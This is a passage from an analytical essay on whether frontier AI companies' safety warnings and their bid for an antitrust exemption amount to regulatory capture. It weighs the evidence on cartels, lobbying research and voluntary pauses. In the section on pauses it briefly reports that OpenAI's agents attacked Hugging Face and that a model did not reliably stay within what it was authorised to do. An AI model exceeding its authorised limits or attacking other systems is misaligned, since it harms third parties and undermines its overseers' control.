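Some of the spending may have little to do with any particular rule. The four largest AI super PACs spent $28 million on 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million on 30 Republicans, and their candidates almost always won. Many of them would probably have won anyway, and a donor who helps a likely winner can expect access to that person in office.

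### The request for an antitrust exemption

The proposed exemption from antitrust law gives critics their strongest case for calling the companies a cartel. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them slow development together.

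Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He thinks the companies want barriers to protect them from challengers. Asking for both deserves suspicion because a cartel needs both an agreement among its members and a rule that holds outsiders back.

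Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest as well, but he is also one of the people such an agreement would be most likely to hurt.

The frontier companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. Officials have said much the same. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier company that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI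 Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The precedent that officials cite is a 2014 statement by the two antitrust agencies that companies could share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. But Mondaq points out that this policy does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or release dates. Amodei's proposal depends on coordinating pace, which might need a waiver, so his legal worry may be genuine. Coordinating pace is also the part of his plan that most resembles a cartel.

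Antitrust lawyers disagree about how a court would view an agreement among AI companies to slow down. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies have made such an agreement harder to defend by talking about slowing down, because economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output. He says they could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is lawful.

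Clubic also describes a case in which cooperation harmed the public. European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could do the same by agreeing on a safety standard and promising one another not to exceed it.

The details of an agreement would help a regulator tell a safety agreement from a cartel. A safety agreement could let any developer join, keep prices and customers out of the discussion, and give a public body the power to end it. If members could exclude newcomers or decide among themselves when to resume, it would be much harder to rebut the charge that they had formed a cartel. The companies' request is relevant to the motive version of the capture claim, but it is too early to say whether the effect version is true until such terms exist.

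### Evidence of capture through weak rules

Much of the research on the AI industry's influence finds companies trying to avoid or soften regulation. The AI Accountability Lab identified 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, political donations and retaliation against whistleblowers. It also listed 11 arguments that recurred in the 100 articles it studied. The two most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15). The other nine are also arguments against regulation, for postponing it or for a gentler kind, and none of the 11 is a warning of catastrophe.

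These numbers depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum, but in only 3% of the 75 found through a systematic search of Reuters reports. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. The team says its study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs.

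The Reuters articles also stop in March 2025, well before the warnings of 2026, and the researchers count breaches of copyright and privacy law as capture. Their findings are therefore a reason to take capture through weak rules seriously, but they can't rule out the kind critics of AI safety have in mind.

Yew and Judge describe how safety work itself could produce weak rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised to add protections if tests show that a model has become dangerously capable. The companies present the tests as rigorous enough to rely on, which makes voluntary promises look sufficient, but they also describe the science of testing as too young for detailed laws. Each claim may be reasonable, but together they support leaving the companies in charge for now.

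On this account, a sincere warning about AI can still help delay a law, because it directs attention to the technical problems that the companies know most about. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that anyone is lying. Their argument is an interpretation of public documents, and it fits the companies' conduct over SB 1047 better than over SB 53, which Anthropic supported.

Conrad Stosz, who used to run the federal centre that tests AI models, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that centre, which was equipped to provide it. Daniel Kokotajlo went further and said that all the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's demand for action. Amodei has asked governments to make evaluators' access compulsory, which counts against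 this reading of Anthropic, though a law could still let the company choose the evaluator.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 possible federal rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups. They should have supplied more if they were swamping regulators with technical material. The team concludes that companies are unlikely to capture regulators through the information in comments alone. Companies can still make their case in private meetings, which leave no such record.

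### Whether warnings are a sensible way to seek capture

Alexander argues that warning about deadly AI would be a poor way for these companies to pursue regulatory capture. A firm that only wanted to burden its rivals with a costly audit could campaign for it as fraud prevention or consumer protection. Telling voters that its product might kill them invites much harsher measures, including bans. The warnings have also annoyed the officials who would have to grant any favours. Ferguson, Sacks and Vance all responded with suspicion.

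So far the results support Alexander. After more than three years of warnings, the companies have no federal licence to protect them, and the state laws they have accepted exempt the small firms they supposedly want to exclude. But companies sometimes pursue bad strategies, and Altman may have thought in 2023 that a licence was within reach. Alexander's argument is also weaker for a company that expects regulation whatever it does, because warning the public and then offering a moderate bill could be sensible in that position.

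### Why the companies do not simply stop

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objects that people who fear what they are building could stop building it. Sacks made the same point to Amodei and Altman. It is a fair challenge to chief executives, who can halt their own projects, but an engineer has less power to stop the work because her employer can replace her.

The companies reply that if one of them stopped, the others would carry on. To test this excuse with invented numbers, suppose four companies each have a 5% chance of building a catastrophic system this year. The chance that at least one does is about 19%. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 14%, and if all four stop, it falls to zero. A company that stopped alone would therefore remove about a quarter of the danger but lose most of its business.

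A sincere leader could reasonably prefer an agreement that removed all the danger. He would still have some reason to stop alone, unless he thought his company was the most careful of the four and made the others safer by staying in the race. Anthropic's founders have always made a similar argument, which suits their interests whether or not it is true.

The objection is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. A better test is whether companies accept smaller losses on their own when no law requires it.

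### Pauses, and a weaker promise to pause

In 2026 both companies accepted some losses of this kind. According to Holland & Knight, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed its wider development. The company's own account, *Path to Astra*, says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after another incident, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

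The capture explanation does not account for these actions, because no rule held back either company's rivals and neither company had a guarantee that its rivals would also wait.

But a company also has ordinary commercial reasons to hold back a model that ignores its limits. Customers might sue if it broke into someone's computers, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Suppose a sincere company had a 60% chance of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and one that cared only about profit had a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise an undecided reader's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to 60%. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI had held back a model that behaved well in every test, on the grounds that safety research in general had fallen behind.

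Before it asked for a slowdown, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, for cases in which it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Even the original promise cost the company little at first. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that the policy would not "alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products".

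Seven months after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, Amodei asked for rules that would slow every frontier company. His critics can say that he gave up a restraint that bound only Anthropic and then requested one that would also bind its rivals. He can answer that anyone who had concluded that stopping alone achieves little would do the same. The change fits both accounts about equally well, so it is weak evidence for either. The weaker promise did make it easier for Anthropic to issue warnings, because the company is now less likely to have to act on them alone. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has agreed to admit can check whether it keeps its commitments, but its commitment to pause is now weaker than the one it made in 2023.
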